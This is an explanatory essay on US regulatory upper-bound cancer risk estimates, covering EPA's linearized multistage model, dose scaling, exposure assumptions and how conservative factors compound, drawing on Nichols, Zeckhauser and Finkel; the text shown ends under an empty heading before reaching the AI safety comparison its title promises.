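# Upper-bound risk estimates in US regulation, the charge that they misdirect effort, and their counterpart in AI safety

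## What an upper-bound risk estimate is and why US agencies used one

An upper-bound risk estimate is a figure that the true risk of a substance or activity is unlikely to exceed. From the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution and pesticides, produced such figures for chemicals that might cause cancer and called them "plausible upper bounds". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets limits on exposure at work, also tended to use high estimates. Officials used the figures to decide which chemicals to control and how strictly. Critics said the figures overstated the danger, and did so more for some chemicals than for others.

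*The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 critique by the Harvard policy scholars Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, opens with an agency that has two sets of assumptions about a hazard. Under one set, the hazard gives cancer to 1 person in 100,000; under the other, to 1 in 10,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that most agencies would adopt the higher figure, even if the assumptions behind it were far less likely to be right. In this literature, an assumption chosen because it gives a high estimate is called "conservative". Agencies choose such assumptions as a precaution, reasoning that a guess that is too low may permit preventable deaths, while one that is too high mostly wastes money.

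### What the numbers mean

The figures in that case are excess lifetime risks, meaning the amount an exposure adds to a person's lifetime probability of cancer. If someone has a 30 percent chance of cancer without the exposure and a 30.01 percent chance with it, the excess is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000.

To calculate such a figure, an assessor needs to know how response varies with dose. The dose is the amount of the substance a person takes in, often measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The response is the share of people or animals that develop cancer at that dose. Cancer potency is the added lifetime probability of cancer per unit of daily dose. If the potency is 0.01 per milligram per kilogram per day and the daily dose is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, the excess lifetime risk is 0.01 × 0.01, again 1 in 10,000. EPA usually averaged a person's exposure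 over a lifetime, so a short, heavy exposure counted the same as a long, light one with the same total.

Potency is estimated from data, so the estimate is subject to chance. If 5 of 50 rats on a given dose develop tumours, and untreated rats never do, the best-fit estimate, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the value that makes the observed result most probable, which here is 10 percent. But a true rate of 15 percent could easily produce the same result. The upper confidence limit is the highest value consistent with the data at a stated confidence level, usually 95 percent. For these rats it is about 20 percent, because at that true rate, 5 or fewer of the 50 would develop tumours only about 1 time in 20. The limit allows for chance in the selection of animals, but not for the possibility that rats are a poor guide to people.

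That larger kind of doubt calls for probabilities of another sort, the weights that a scientist would put on rival assumptions. Later in their article Nichols and Zeckhauser returned to their opening case and supplied some: 90 percent for the assumptions that give 1 in 100,000, and 10 percent for those that give 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the data fit the lower figure better, so that 1 in 100,000 is the best-fit estimate. The median, the value with half the probability on either side of it, is 1 in 100,000 as well, since nine-tenths of the weight sits there. The expected value is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability:

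0.9 × (1 in 100,000) + 0.1 × (1 in 10,000) = 1.9 in 100,000.

So the expected value is almost twice the best-fit estimate and about a fifth of the figure the agency would use. It also responds to bad possibilities in a way that the median does not. If the 1 in 10,000 were 1 in 1,000, still at a weight of 10 percent, the median would stay at 1 in 100,000 while the expected value would rise to about 11 in 100,000. People who complain that an upper bound is "too high" may therefore be comparing it with quite different estimates, and a bound that looks absurd beside the median can look much less so beside the expected value.

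### Why assessors extrapolate from high doses

Most of the risks that concern regulators are too small to observe. If a million people breathe a chemical that carries an excess lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, about 100 of them will develop cancer because of it over some 70 years. That is one or two people a year, and their tumours can't be told apart from those with other causes. Nichols and Zeckhauser cited an EPA study of several dozen toxic substances in the air. Using all the standard conservative assumptions, the study estimated that these substances caused fewer than 2,000 cancers a year, when Americans were contracting 850,000 a year from every cause. An excess of less than a quarter of 1 percent, spread across the country, can't be distinguished from ordinary variation in cancer rates.

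EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986) conceded that studies of human populations can detect only comparatively large increases in cancer. A study that finds no increase cannot prove a substance harmless, but a good one can set an upper limit on the harm.

Animal experiments have the same difficulty. A laboratory that gives 50 rats a realistic dose and finds no tumours has learned little, since a true risk of nearly 6 percent would still produce no tumours in 50 rats about 1 time in 20. That is about 600 times the risk in question, which is 1 in 10,000. Even 10,000 rats would yield only one extra tumour on average, which nobody could distinguish from the tumours that rats develop anyway.

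Laboratories therefore raise the dose to about the most that the animals can tolerate, so that any effect can be detected in a group of only a few dozen. Human data, where they exist, tend to come from heavily exposed workers. For benzene, a component of petrol, EPA used data on workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million to estimate the risk at the several parts per billion found in ordinary air, a concentration tens of thousands of times lower.

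The data do little to show which curve connects the two ends, so someone has to choose one. In one hypothetical case, a dose of 100 units gives cancer to 10 percent of the animals, and people receive 0.1 units. If risk falls in proportion to dose, the risk to people is 1 in 10,000. If it falls with the square of the dose, the risk is 1 in 10 million. If there is a threshold, a dose below which the substance does nothing, the risk may be zero. All three curves can fit the result at 100 units. EPA acknowledged that different models could fit the observations reasonably well and still give very different risks at low doses, and that a good fit was not an effective way to choose between them. Applying the result to people requires a further assumption, because they differ from rodents in size, life span and metabolism.

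An assessor who cannot find out which curve is right can still ask which credible curve gives the highest risk. The risk from that curve is an upper bound, and in the 1970s EPA thought it could estimate one.

### From pesticide hearings to written guidelines

EPA was created in December 1970 and soon moved to suspend or cancel most uses of several major pesticides, including DDT. Elizabeth Anderson, who directed the agency's office of health assessment, described this period in *Quantitative Approaches in Use in the United States to Assess Cancer Risk*. At the time EPA had no internal procedure for judging cancer risk. Much of the science reached it through expert witnesses in adversarial hearings, and its lawyers condensed the testimony into short statements that became known as "cancer principles". Scientists, companies and members of Congress took these for agency policy. They feared that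 EPA would treat all substances that caused tumours in animals as equal threats, whatever their potency, and would push exposure to them towards zero. Anderson pointed out that the head of the agency had never taken that position and had weighed risks against benefits for each use of a pesticide.

EPA responded to this alarm by publishing interim guidelines in 1976. According to Anderson, it was the first federal agency to adopt guidelines for assessing cancer risk. Assessors were to estimate how likely a substance was to cause cancer in humans and then, assuming it did, how much harm it would do at present and projected exposures. They expressed the harm as a range. The top came from a model in which risk is proportional to dose at low doses, with no threshold, and the bottom approached zero. Anderson wrote that most American scientists regarded the linear model as a plausible upper bound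 because the true risk was unlikely to exceed it.

She argued that such a rough figure was worth publishing because officials with no numbers at all would generally require the best available control technology. Carcinogens differ in potency by a factor of 50 million or more, so the same requirement could leave people underprotected in one case and impose heavy costs for a trivial gain in another.

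Upper-bound estimates were a moderating influence when people feared a zero-risk policy. They let officials dismiss small risks in good conscience, because if the upper bound is negligible, the actual risk is too. Anderson gave the example of the FDA, which used the straight-line model to justify leaving lead acetate, a suspected carcinogen, in hair dyes. A high upper bound is much less useful for judging how large a risk actually is, or whether it is larger than another risk, and most of the later dispute is about these uses.

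Other agencies were moving toward a similar approach. In 1979 EPA, the FDA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Department of Agriculture's food-safety service jointly published the Interagency Regulatory Liaison Group's *Scientific Bases for Identification of Potential Carcinogens and Estimation of Risks* for comment. According to Anderson, the group suggested the straight-line model when an agency used only one model.

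Disputes over particular substances continued, and Congress ordered a study of how agencies assessed risk. A National Research Council committee, working under the National Academy of Sciences, produced *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Frank Press, the council's chairman, mentioned recent decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos that opponents had questioned. The committee concluded that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising agencies would not fix, and it proposed no radical change in who assessed risk.

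Its lasting contribution was to separate risk assessment, which estimates a risk, from risk management, which decides what to do about it in light of the law, the costs and the politics. The committee broke assessment into four parts: whether a substance can cause cancer, how response varies with dose, how much exposure people receive, and a statement of the risk with its uncertainties. It also urged agencies to write "inference guidelines", rules for what assessors should assume where the science is inconclusive.

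The two activities were never as separate as their definitions suggest. In a passage that EPA later quoted, the committee granted that judgments made on incomplete information inevitably draw on policy as well as science. Nichols and Zeckhauser supported the separation but accused the agencies of breaching it. They argued that choosing to err on the high side means deciding how much caution the public should pay for, and that assessors were making this decision in the name of science before any accountable official reviewed the matter. EPA could reply that it had at least disclosed its policy choices, since it added phrases such as "the Agency takes the position that" to its guidelines to identify them.

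### What EPA claimed for the figure in 1986

Those guidelines, which EPA issued in September 1986 and replaced in 2005, revised the 1976 document and carried out the council's advice. For chemicals without good evidence on how they cause cancer, EPA's standard procedure was the linearized multistage model, a statistical method that makes risk proportional to dose at low doses. EPA described the result as a plausible upper limit that was consistent with some proposed mechanisms of cancer but "does not necessarily give a realistic prediction of the risk". It said the true risk was unknown and might be as low as zero, and it told assessors to state the whole range explicitly.

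The true risk might be zero, either because the dose-response curve fell to zero at low doses or because the substance did not cause cancer in people at all. EPA calculated risks for many chemicals from animal evidence alone, so it asked assessors to print a code for the strength of the evidence beside each number. In its example, a lifetime risk of 2 in 10,000 from a "probable human carcinogen" appears as 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> [B2], where B2 usually means sufficient evidence in animals and inadequate or no evidence in humans. EPA used one significant figure because it thought the methods could not support more.

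EPA wrote that there was no established procedure for making a best estimate within the range. It said it would provide "most likely" or "best" estimates if data and procedures became available, and expected this to be most feasible where it had human data at doses close to people's actual exposures. This defence is more modest than an appeal to prudence, since it implies that EPA reported the top of the range partly because that was the only point, apart from zero, that it knew how to calculate.

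EPA received 62 sets of comments on a draft, 28 of them from corporations. The main criticism of its numerical method was that the agency would use one model and arrive at one number. EPA said it did not intend to do this and promised to report assumptions and uncertainties as far as possible. But Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that the agency's administrator and his political deputies usually received only the upper bound, and rarely heard the range of plausible estimates or the most likely one. They gave no count of cases. If they were right, the warnings in the guidelines did not reach the people who most needed them.

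Upper-bound estimates raise the questions of whether they are too high and whether they change which hazards get attention. An upper bound should exceed the true risk most of the time, so the first question depends on how far above it lies, and whether it falls below the true risk for some chemicals or some especially sensitive people. On the second question, if every estimate were ten times too high, the order of the hazards would stay the same, though officials might still spend too much on all of them. But if one estimate were twice the true risk and another a hundred times, officials could put the smaller hazard first. Nichols and Zeckhauser charged that this was happening.

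## How EPA computed the upper bound for a carcinogen

The gap between an upper bound and the true risk depends on how assessors calculate the bound. Under EPA's 1986 guidelines, they chose a set of animal results, counted the tumours, fitted a curve to the counts, and converted the animals' dose to a human one. They then estimated how much of the substance people took in and compared the resulting risk with a limit. At most of these steps, EPA could choose between a higher and a lower figure, and it usually chose the higher.

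### Choosing the animals and counting the tumours

EPA preferred good studies of exposed people. For many chemicals it had only animal experiments, and their results could conflict. For example, a substance might cause tumours in female mice but none in male rats. EPA told assessors to use the species that responds most like humans. If they did not know which species that was, they were to present every acceptable result but give the greatest emphasis to the most sensitive animals, because people might be equally sensitive. A negative result in one species did not generally cancel a positive result in another.

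Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the research institute Resources for the Future, argued in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that this practice was less extreme than it sounds. He pointed out that EPA rarely had dozens of species to pick from and usually had four groups: male and female rats, and male and female mice. The most sensitive of the four might still be less sensitive than humans.

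Picking the highest of four results does raise the estimate, though, even if the groups have the same true tumour rate. Suppose each group has 50 animals and that rate is 4 percent. Each group will have 2 tumours on average, but the highest of the four will average about 3.5. The error is much worse when the most sensitive animals respond for a reason that does not apply to people. Finkel described certain substances that cause kidney cancer in male rats only because the rats have a protein that is arguably unique to them. For those substances, perhaps including unleaded petrol, the true human risk may be zero.

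He also objected that an agency discourages testing when it announces that it will use whichever test gives the highest potency. A company then has almost no reason to pay for another test, since a new result can raise the estimate but can't lower it.

Assessors generally counted benign tumours along with malignant ones, on the grounds that benign tumours often become malignant. They left out only those they thought could not become malignant, and EPA required them to state how much of the estimated risk came from benign tumours. If an animal study showed significant tumour increases in several organs, they counted every animal with a tumour in any of those organs, which generally gives a higher total than counting one organ alone.

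Many of the public comments on EPA's draft were about mouse liver tumours. These tumours are common in some strains of untreated mice, and critics thought they might result from tissue damage and regrowth. EPA decided it could not ignore them. It would treat them as sufficient evidence of cancer in animals if the study met EPA's other conditions, such as replication, but assessors could downgrade the evidence in particular cases.

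### Fitting a curve to the counts

EPA's standard method, the linearized multistage procedure, starts from the idea that a cell becomes cancerous by passing through several stages, and that a chemical can speed up some of them. If d is the daily dose, the lifetime probability of cancer is

P(d) = 1 − exp[−(q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub>d + q<sub>2</sub>d<sup>2</sup> + … + q<sub>k</sub>d<sup>k</sup>)].

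Assessors estimate the coefficients, q<sub>0</sub> to q<sub>k</sub>, from the tumour counts. None may be negative, so the calculated risk never falls as the dose rises. The first, q<sub>0</sub>, accounts for the cancers that occur without any dose. To isolate the effect of the chemical, assessors calculate the extra risk, which is the probability that the dose causes cancer in an animal that would otherwise have escaped it:

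[P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)] = 1 − exp[−(q<sub>1</sub>d + q<sub>2</sub>d<sup>2</sup> + … + q<sub>k</sub>d<sup>k</sup>)].

When x is small, 1 − exp(−x) nearly equals x. As the dose d shrinks, d<sup>2</sup> and the higher powers shrink much faster than d. So at low doses the extra risk is about q<sub>1</sub>d, where q<sub>1</sub> is the cancer potency.

Suppose q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> are both 0.01. At a laboratory dose of 10, the linear term, q<sub>1</sub>d, is 0.1 and the squared term is 1, so the squared term accounts for most of the tumours. At a human dose of 0.001, the linear term is 1 in 100,000 and the squared term is 1 in 100 million. Nearly all the risk to people therefore comes from q<sub>1</sub>, which had little effect on the laboratory results and which the experiment can measure only poorly.

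EPA had a biological argument for supposing that q<sub>1</sub> was above zero. If a chemical speeds up a process that already causes cancer in the population, a small dose adds slightly to that process. If risk rises smoothly with dose, a small increase in dose raises the risk roughly in proportion. EPA admitted that the mechanisms of cancer were largely unknown, and scientists later tested the assumption of linearity against experience.

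EPA had assessors use the upper confidence limit on q<sub>1</sub>, written q<sub>1</sub>*, rather than the best-fit estimate. A computer program raises q<sub>1</sub> in small steps and refits the other coefficients to the counts each time. It stops at the largest value of q<sub>1</sub> that is consistent with the data at the 95 percent level. This limit is above zero even when the best-fit estimate is zero, so the calculated risk is always proportional to dose at low doses, which is why EPA called the procedure "linearized".

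A simple hypothetical case shows the arithmetic. A laboratory gives 50 rats 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight every day, and 2 of them develop tumours. None of the 50 untreated rats do. EPA would not have relied on a result this weak, because if 2 of the 100 rats were going to develop tumours even without the chemical, both would be in the dosed group about 1 time in 4.

With one dose and no background cancer, assessors can use the simplest version of the model, the "one-hit" curve: P(d) = 1 − exp(−q<sub>1</sub>d). The best-fit tumour rate at the tested dose is 2 in 50, or 0.04. The exact 95 percent upper confidence limit is 0.1206. Solving the equation for q<sub>1</sub> gives two slopes, in units of risk per milligram per kilogram per day:

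- best fit: −ln(1 − 0.04) / 10 = 0.0041
- upper limit: −ln(1 − 0.1206) / 10 = 0.0129

The upper slope is about three times the best-fit slope, partly because the experiment was small. If 20 of 500 rats had developed tumours, the best-fit rate would still be 4 percent, but the upper limit would fall from 12 percent to just under 6 percent.

Finkel used the same count of 2 in 50 to defend the upper limit. If the true rate were 4 percent and the laboratory ran the test 100 more times, he reasoned, it would find 5 or more tumours in about 5 of those runs. Anyone who saw only one such run would give 10 percent or more as the best estimate. His 10 percent is slightly below the exact limit of 12 percent because he asked what results a true rate of 4 percent might produce, while the exact limit comes from asking which true rates might produce 2 tumours.

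### Why EPA distrusted the best fit

When an experiment has several dose groups, the gap between the best fit and the upper limit can be far larger than threefold, and the best fit is less stable than the upper limit. Finkel showed this with an example from Dennis Paustenbach, a critic of EPA's methods. Laboratories in "New York" and "San Francisco" run the same experiment and get the same results except for one tumour. At a dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day, the best-fit risk is about 1 in 1.7 million from the New York data and almost exactly 1 in 10,000 from the San Francisco data. These best-fit estimates differ by a factor of 174, while the upper limits differ by only 25 percent.

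An invented example shows how one tumour can matter so much. A laboratory has three groups of 50 rats. None of the untreated rats develops a tumour, and 20 of those on 10 milligrams per kilogram do. The best fit then depends on the count in the middle group, on 5 milligrams. If risk depends only on the square of the dose, halving the dose should cut the tumour rate from 40 percent to about 12 percent, which is 6 rats. If the laboratory finds 6, the squared term accounts for the results and the best-fit q<sub>1</sub> is close to zero, at 0.00005. If it finds 7, that is slightly too many for the squared term alone, and the best-fit q<sub>1</sub> rises to 0.009. At a dose of 0.01 milligrams, this raises the best-fit risk from 1 in a million to 93 in a million. The upper limit on q<sub>1</sub> moves only from 0.046 to 0.053, because 6 tumours in the middle group could easily have arisen by chance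 from a curve with a substantial linear term.

Finkel considered the best estimate a more arbitrary choice than the upper bound, because one missed diagnosis could cut the estimate by a factor of 174. He compared it to a baseball player's batting average after two games. A team's owner would be wise to wait for many more games before paying for that average, but testing is so slow and expensive that regulators never get that much data.

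This is a strong argument against relying on the best-fit q<sub>1</sub> alone, but it does not show that the upper limit is close to the truth. In the invented experiment, the upper-limit risk at a dose of 0.01 is about 450 times the best-fit risk when the middle group has 6 tumours, and about 6 times when it has 7. An official who saw only the two upper limits would think the results nearly identical and would not learn that one was compatible with almost no risk at low doses. Finkel conceded that the upper limit may sometimes obscure real differences among chemicals. He also agreed with Paustenbach that assessors should report how far the upper limit exceeds the best fit.

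The 95 percent limit accounts only for chance in the selection of animals, not for the choice of curve, so it does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true human risk is lower than the bound. In the case of 2 rats in 50, the upper one-hit slope gives a risk in rats of about 1.3 in a million at 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram per day. If an assessor keeps the same 95 percent limit at the laboratory dose but assumes that risk rises with the square of the dose, the figure is about 1 in 80 billion.

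The limit also does not cover the choice of species. In its 2005 guidelines, EPA distinguished "parameter uncertainty", doubt about the numbers in a model, from "model uncertainty", doubt about which model is right. EPA wrote that statistics can express most parameter uncertainty, but that the full extent of model uncertainty usually cannot be quantified. So the probability that the true risk is below the bound may be much higher than 95 percent, or lower if people are more sensitive than the test animals.

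### From rats to people

To apply a slope from rats to humans, an assessor must decide what human dose is equivalent to a rat's. The simplest rule is to equate doses per kilogram of body weight, so that 10 milligrams per kilogram has the same effect in both species. EPA instead equated doses per unit of body surface area, because some drug effects vary with surface area across species.

The choice matters because a small animal has more surface area per kilogram. Surface area is roughly proportional to weight raised to the power 2/3, so the conversion factor is the cube root of the weight ratio. A 70-kilogram person weighs 200 times as much as a 0.35-kilogram rat, so the factor for the rat is about 6. For a 30-gram mouse it is about 13. Under this rule, a person who receives about 1.7 milligrams per kilogram runs the same risk as a rat that receives 10 milligrams per kilogram.

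Several commenters on the draft guidelines said that body weight was also an appropriate basis for scaling and that EPA should use both methods. EPA replied that the drug data justified surface area, and promised to mention the uncertainty in its summaries. EPA chose the upper confidence limit because it was high, but it defended surface area as the better description of how animals and people compare. Leaving out the factor of 6 assumes that a person is no more sensitive, per kilogram, than a rat, though critics could count the factor as another layer of caution.

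### Exposure and the limit

To calculate risk, assessors needed an estimate of the dose as well as the potency. They often estimated the dose for a "maximally exposed individual", a hypothetical person who lives where exposure is highest. At a hazardous waste site, for example, they might assume that this person was exposed to the concentration measured at the edge of the property, directly in the path of the contaminated groundwater. Finkel noted that at some sites the nearest resident lives hundreds of yards away or off to one side, so the estimate is far too high, while at others the assumption is almost correct. He disputed much of the case against EPA, but he accepted Nichols and Zeckhauser's complaint that such rules exaggerate some hazards more than others. He also found some exposure scenarios hard to believe, such as one in which a child seemed to get most of its nourishment from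 the fallout of a waste incinerator.

Exposure estimates could also be too low. Assessors used air-pollution models designed for flat country, and Finkel pointed out that hills, valleys and buildings can make these models underpredict exposure in some places, particularly near the source. When EPA collected better data on arsenic from a smelter in Tacoma, Washington, it cut its estimate of emissions from the main stacks to about a quarter and roughly doubled its estimate of leaks from valves and other equipment. The leaks were much closer to the ground, where people breathe, so the two corrections tended to cancel out.

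Dose also depends on body size. In 2005 EPA calculated that a 9-kilogram infant who drinks 1 litre of water a day takes in 3.9 times as much of a contaminant per kilogram of body weight as a 70-kilogram adult who drinks 2 litres. An assessor who considers only the adult will understate the infant's dose.

Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated sites, adopted a less extreme standard in 1989. Its assessors estimate the "reasonable maximum exposure", the highest exposure they can reasonably expect at a site, by combining some high values with some average ones. By the early 1990s, the programme's standard assumptions for an adult were an average body weight of 70 kilograms and high values for drinking local water, at 2 litres a day, 350 days a year, for 30 years.

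In the same hypothetical case, suppose that drinking water contains 3.5 micrograms of the chemical per litre. A 70-kilogram adult who drinks 2 litres of it every day for a 70-year lifetime takes in 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram per day. The table compares two assessors who agree on that dose. One uses the upper limit and scales doses by surface area, while the other uses the best fit and scales them by body weight.

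| Step | Best-fit route | Conservative route |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour rate in rats at 10 mg/kg/day | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Slope in rats, per mg/kg/day | 0.0041 | 0.0129 |
| Factor for scaling to humans | 1 | about 6 |
| Slope in humans, per mg/kg/day | 0.0041 | 0.077 |
| Excess lifetime risk at 0.0001 mg/kg/day | 0.4 in a million | 8 in a million |

If the limit is 1 in a million, one assessor finds the water acceptable and the other does not, although both began with the same 2 rats. The confidence limit raises the estimate by a factor of a little over 3 and the scaling by a factor of 6, for a combined factor of about 19. Either choice alone would have put the risk above the limit, at 1.3 in a million for the confidence limit and 2.4 in a million for the scaling. Superfund's assumptions about how long people drink the water would lower the conservative estimate to about 3 in a million, still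 above the limit.

Under the Superfund regulations of 1990, EPA generally accepts an excess lifetime risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and uses 1 in a million as the starting point for clean-up goals. A risk of 8 in a million is above the starting point but well inside the range, so it need not lead to action. The regulations define the range in terms of an upper-bound risk. If an agency replaced the upper bound with a best-fit estimate and kept the same limit, it would therefore relax the standard, by a factor of about 3 in this case.

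### The procedure since 2005

Under EPA's March 2005 guidelines, assessors fit a curve only within or near the range of doses tested. They use the curve to find the dose that causes tumours in an extra 10 percent of animals, or sometimes 5 or 1 percent, and take the lower confidence limit on that dose. EPA calls this limit the "point of departure". A lower dose for the same effect means a more potent chemical, so a lower limit on the dose serves the same purpose as an upper limit on the slope.

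If assessors don't know how a chemical causes cancer, or have evidence that its effect is linear at low doses, they draw a straight line from the point of departure down to zero. When the point of departure is the 10 percent dose, the slope is 0.10 divided by that dose. EPA separated the two stages because different curves usually agree where there are data, down to responses as low as 1 percent, but disagree below that. The old procedure took its low-dose slope from a fitted curve, which could make the slope look like an experimental finding. In the new procedure, the straight line is plainly a default assumption, which EPA described as protective of health.

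EPA also changed the scaling rule. For substances that people swallow, it now treats doses as equivalent when they are proportional to body weight raised to the power 3/4. The scaling factor is the fourth root of the ratio of human to animal body weight, about 4 for a rat and 7 for a mouse. EPA described this as an unbiased estimate "rather than a conservative one".

In the hypothetical case, the upper one-hit curve reaches a 10 percent response at 8.2 milligrams per kilogram per day. A straight line from that point to the origin has a slope of 0.10 / 8.2 = 0.0122 in rats, compared with 0.0129 under the old procedure. After scaling to humans, the risk from the drinking water is about 5 in a million, down from 8, and nearly all of the drop comes from the change in scaling.

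A companion document from the same year cancels this reduction for some carcinogens that work by damaging DNA. When assessors lack data on how such a chemical affects the young, they multiply its potency by 10 for exposure before age two and by 3 from then until sixteen. This raises the total risk from constant exposure over a 70-year life by a factor of about 1.7. If the chemical in the water is one of these, the estimate returns to about 8 in a million.

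EPA also gave assessors more room to depart from the straight line. If they can show that a chemical causes tumours by a process whose effect falls faster than the dose, they can calculate a reference dose instead of a slope. A reference dose is a daily amount unlikely to cause appreciable harm. EPA told assessors to present a central estimate of the point of departure alongside its upper and lower limits, as far as practicable. It suggested that the central estimate might be the better one to emphasise when ranking chemicals by cancer hazard, the use that had worried Nichols and Zeckhauser most.

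The 2005 procedure is still EPA's official guidance. EPA's website presented the guidelines as guidance for staff in April 2026, and ACSH, an advocacy group that wants the methods changed, complains in its opinion piece *Adios, IRIS* that they remain the agency's most recent cancer guidelines. But they have never been binding, and EPA reserved the right to depart from them in any assessment.

The standing of the numbers that EPA produced this way has changed. Many of its potency estimates come from the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assesses chemicals for the whole agency. On 27 April 2026 EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told staff to review decisions that relied on IRIS values, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026). He also directed the offices that regulate air, water, chemicals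 and waste to take a larger part in assessing risks. EPA (2026) noted that these offices already did most of the work on exposure and on the final statement of risk, so the shift mainly concerns hazard and potency.

In his memo, Fotouhi repeated the complaint that IRIS had inflated risks through conservative assumptions. ProPublica reported that he singled out ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. IRIS had found in 2016 that the gas was a more potent carcinogen than scientists previously believed. As a lawyer, Fotouhi had represented Medline, a company that uses it. EPA had begun to move away from IRIS values before the memo. In December 2025 it proposed to drop the IRIS cancer estimate for inhaled formaldehyde from its evaluation of that chemical (Zaleski, 2026, *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*). EPA cited two advisory committees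 that had questioned whether the IRIS values met the legal requirement to use the best available science.

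## What happens when several high estimates are multiplied

A cancer risk estimate is the product of several figures, such as the amount of a substance released and its potency. If several of them are too high, the errors multiply, an effect known as compounding. Nichols and Zeckhauser gave a simple case in which a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors set each at twice its expected value. Because the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values, the estimate is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times the expected risk.

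EPA's benzene estimates may be a real example of high estimates multiplying. In the late 1970s, EPA gave high priority to benzene from plants that make maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, because of emission estimates about five times as high as its final ones. The industry later argued from local weather data that EPA had also overestimated exposure near the plants by more than 50 percent on average. Two EPA analysts thought the agency's potency estimate was four times too high, partly because it understated how much benzene the workers in the original studies had breathed. If all these corrections were right, the first estimate was about 5 × 1.5 × 4 = 30 times too high. A physician retained by industry thought the potency estimate was 10 times too high, which would make the total 75. But the exposure and potency corrections were disputed, and EPA itself had corrected the emissions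 figure.

Disagreements about models can produce much wider gaps. Nichols and Zeckhauser cited a study in which several experts in decision analysis estimated the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, using only two values for each of three factors. The lowest estimate came from a rat study, with doses scaled by body weight and risk assumed to fall faster than the dose. The highest, 35,000 times greater, came from a mouse study, with doses scaled by surface area and risk assumed to be proportional to the dose. Scaling accounts for a factor of only 6 to 13, so the choices of curve and species must together account for a factor of several thousand.

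The factor of 35,000 separates the highest and lowest estimates and does not measure how much the highest one exaggerates the risk. Richard Belzer, in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), gave 35,000 as the ratio of the upper bound to the expected value. Belzer was an economist at the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations. His version is hard to reconcile with the three two-way choices, which give eight combinations. If all eight are equally likely, the highest estimate adds an eighth of its value to the average, so it can't be more than 8 times the expected value. For the ratio to be 35,000, the highest combination would need a probability of less than 1 in 35,000. Yet Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that current knowledge could not determine which set of assumptions was best.

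### The chance that the product is too low

Critics also argued that because a 95th percentile has a 5 percent chance of being too low, the product of five of them has a chance of 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3 million. Finkel, who cited a 1987 report by the consulting firm Environ for this reasoning, thought it bordered on sleight of hand. The 1 in 3 million is the chance that all five figures are too low at once, but one large error can make the product too low. If the true potency is 50 times the assumed value and each of the other four factors is half its assumed value, the true risk is still about three times the estimate.

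To find the correct probability, an assessor needs a distribution for each factor. Risk analysts often use the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve. It suits quantities that people know only to within a factor of 10 or 100. If factor i has median m<sub>i</sub> and its natural logarithm has standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub>, its 95th percentile is m<sub>i</sub> × exp(1.645σ<sub>i</sub>), because the 95th percentile of a normal curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the median.

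Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. On the logarithmic scale, the product of the 95th percentiles is therefore 1.645 × Σσ<sub>i</sub> above the median of the product. If the factors are independent, their variances add, and the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of √(Σσ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>). Dividing the first by the second gives the percentile at which the multiplied bound falls:

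Φ(1.645 × Σσ<sub>i</sub> / √(Σσ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that is less than z standard deviations above its centre. If n factors are equally uncertain, the expression simplifies to Φ(1.645√n).

| Number of equally uncertain factors | Percentile of the multiplied bound | Chance that it is too low | Chance according to the mistaken argument |
|---|---|---|---|
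| 2 | 99.0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |

Finkel gave the correct result for three factors but compared it with the mistaken figure for five, which made the critics' error look larger than it was. He also wrote that the 99.8th percentile holds however broad or narrow the three distributions are, but it holds only if they are equally broad.

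High estimates compound less when one factor is much more uncertain than the others. In Finkel's usage, a quantity is uncertain "by a factor of 100" if it very probably lies between a hundredth of its median and a hundred times its median, so σ is ln(100)/2, or 2.3. If potency is uncertain by a factor of 100 and two exposure factors by a factor of 2 each, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives the 98.2nd percentile of the product, which has a 1 in 55 chance of being too low. This case is probably closer to a typical cancer assessment than one with three equally uncertain factors, since potency is usually the hardest figure to estimate.

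Independent lognormal factors therefore compound most when their spreads are equal. The EPA staff paper *Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (2004) reports a common complaint that multiplying two 95th percentiles gives a result above the 99th percentile, and multiplying three gives one above the 99.9th. If the factors are independent and lognormal, two can reach at most the 99.0th percentile and three the 99.8th.

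How conservative the product is also depends on the percentile chosen for each factor, as Bogen (1994) pointed out for lognormal factors in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*. If three equally uncertain factors are each set at their 90th percentile, their product falls at the 98.7th percentile of its own distribution. The product is then about six times as likely to be an underestimate as it would be with each factor at its 95th percentile.

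All of this assumes the factors are independent. If they tend to be high together, the product varies more and the multiplied bound falls at a lower percentile. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair, three equally uncertain factors give the 97.8th percentile instead of the 99.8th. With perfect correlation there is no compounding, because a single error determines every factor. In Finkel's example of linked errors, an assessor who overlooks an indirect route of exposure may underestimate both the number of people exposed and the concentration they encounter. But if high values of one factor tend to go with low values of another, compounding is worse than the formula indicates.

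### How the bound compares with the mean

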